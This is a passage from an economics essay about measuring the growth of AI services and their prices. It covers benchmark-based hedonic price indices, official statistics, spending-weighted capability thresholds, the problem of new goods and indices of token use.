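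The figure of $31 trillion for the AI services of 2025 comes from applying two years of chained growth to the 2023 value. Nobody would have paid that much for them, and the figure has the same problem as the real output of computers measured in the dollars of a much earlier year. The growth rates are a more reasonable summary, but they still rely on the assumption that users get the full benefit of higher benchmark scores, which the two economists acknowledge is uncertain. As an upper bound, they calculate that such improvements would have added 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if the improvements had passed directly into final output.

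They also argue that AI output is growing extraordinarily fast even if their quality adjustment is too generous. This is convincing because the physical amount of computing, which can be measured without a benchmark, grew by more than 200% a year. The evidence for growth of over 2,000% is much weaker.

### Benchmark scores in official statistics

Official statistics probably miss much of this improvement. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to track software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment. Brookings' *Counting AI*, by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, points out that software companies also add AI features to existing products without changing the price, so the recorded price doesn't reflect the better service. It proposes experimental indices that would adjust for this with benchmark scores or measures of reliability.

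Zhu's results support trying this, since the matched-model method misses most of the estimated fall in prices. But they give little support for using any single hedonic rate in the official index. Statisticians could publish a fall of 59% or 32% a year depending on which of two nearly identical rankings of the models they chose, and both figures treat the scores as exact. Zhu recommends publishing the range of results, testing the spacing of the capability scale as well as its order, and measuring token use every month.

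The successful use of SPEC scores for computer chips is only a partial precedent. SPEC scores are based on running times, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning. Byrne and colleagues also didn't have to link old tests to new ones, which an AI capability scale requires. And a chip's speed reflects what its buyer gets more closely than a language model's exam results reflect the usefulness of an office program that contains the model.

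A statistical office could avoid much of the spacing problem by tracking the cheapest model that reaches each of several fixed scores. This method depends only on how the scores rank the models, so removing the six suspect benchmarks would probably have had little effect. Leaked test questions could still put models in the wrong order.

But the office would have to decide how much weight to give each threshold. This choice matters because Gundlach and Epoch both found that prices fall at very different rates at different levels. The natural choice would be to weight the thresholds by spending, as other price indices do. Public data on spending are poor, but AI companies know what their customers buy, and a statistical office could ask them for this information in confidence. This seems more promising than relying on the distances in a capability score, for which no comparable evidence exists.

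Thresholds don't solve the problem of new goods. When a model reaches a level that no earlier model could, that level has no previous price. Korinek and McKelvey add a new tier to their index only in the month after it appears, so the index leaves out the benefit of the tier's arrival. Hicks's reservation price would fill the gap in principle, but it would require an estimate of what buyers would have paid for a capability that nobody was selling.

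Brookings also proposes a separate index of how much AI people use, based on providers' token counts converted to a common unit. It could quickly show which industries are adopting AI. But unless the index adjusts for how many tokens each model needs, switching to a model that uses ten times as many tokens for the same job would look like a tenfold increase in AI use.
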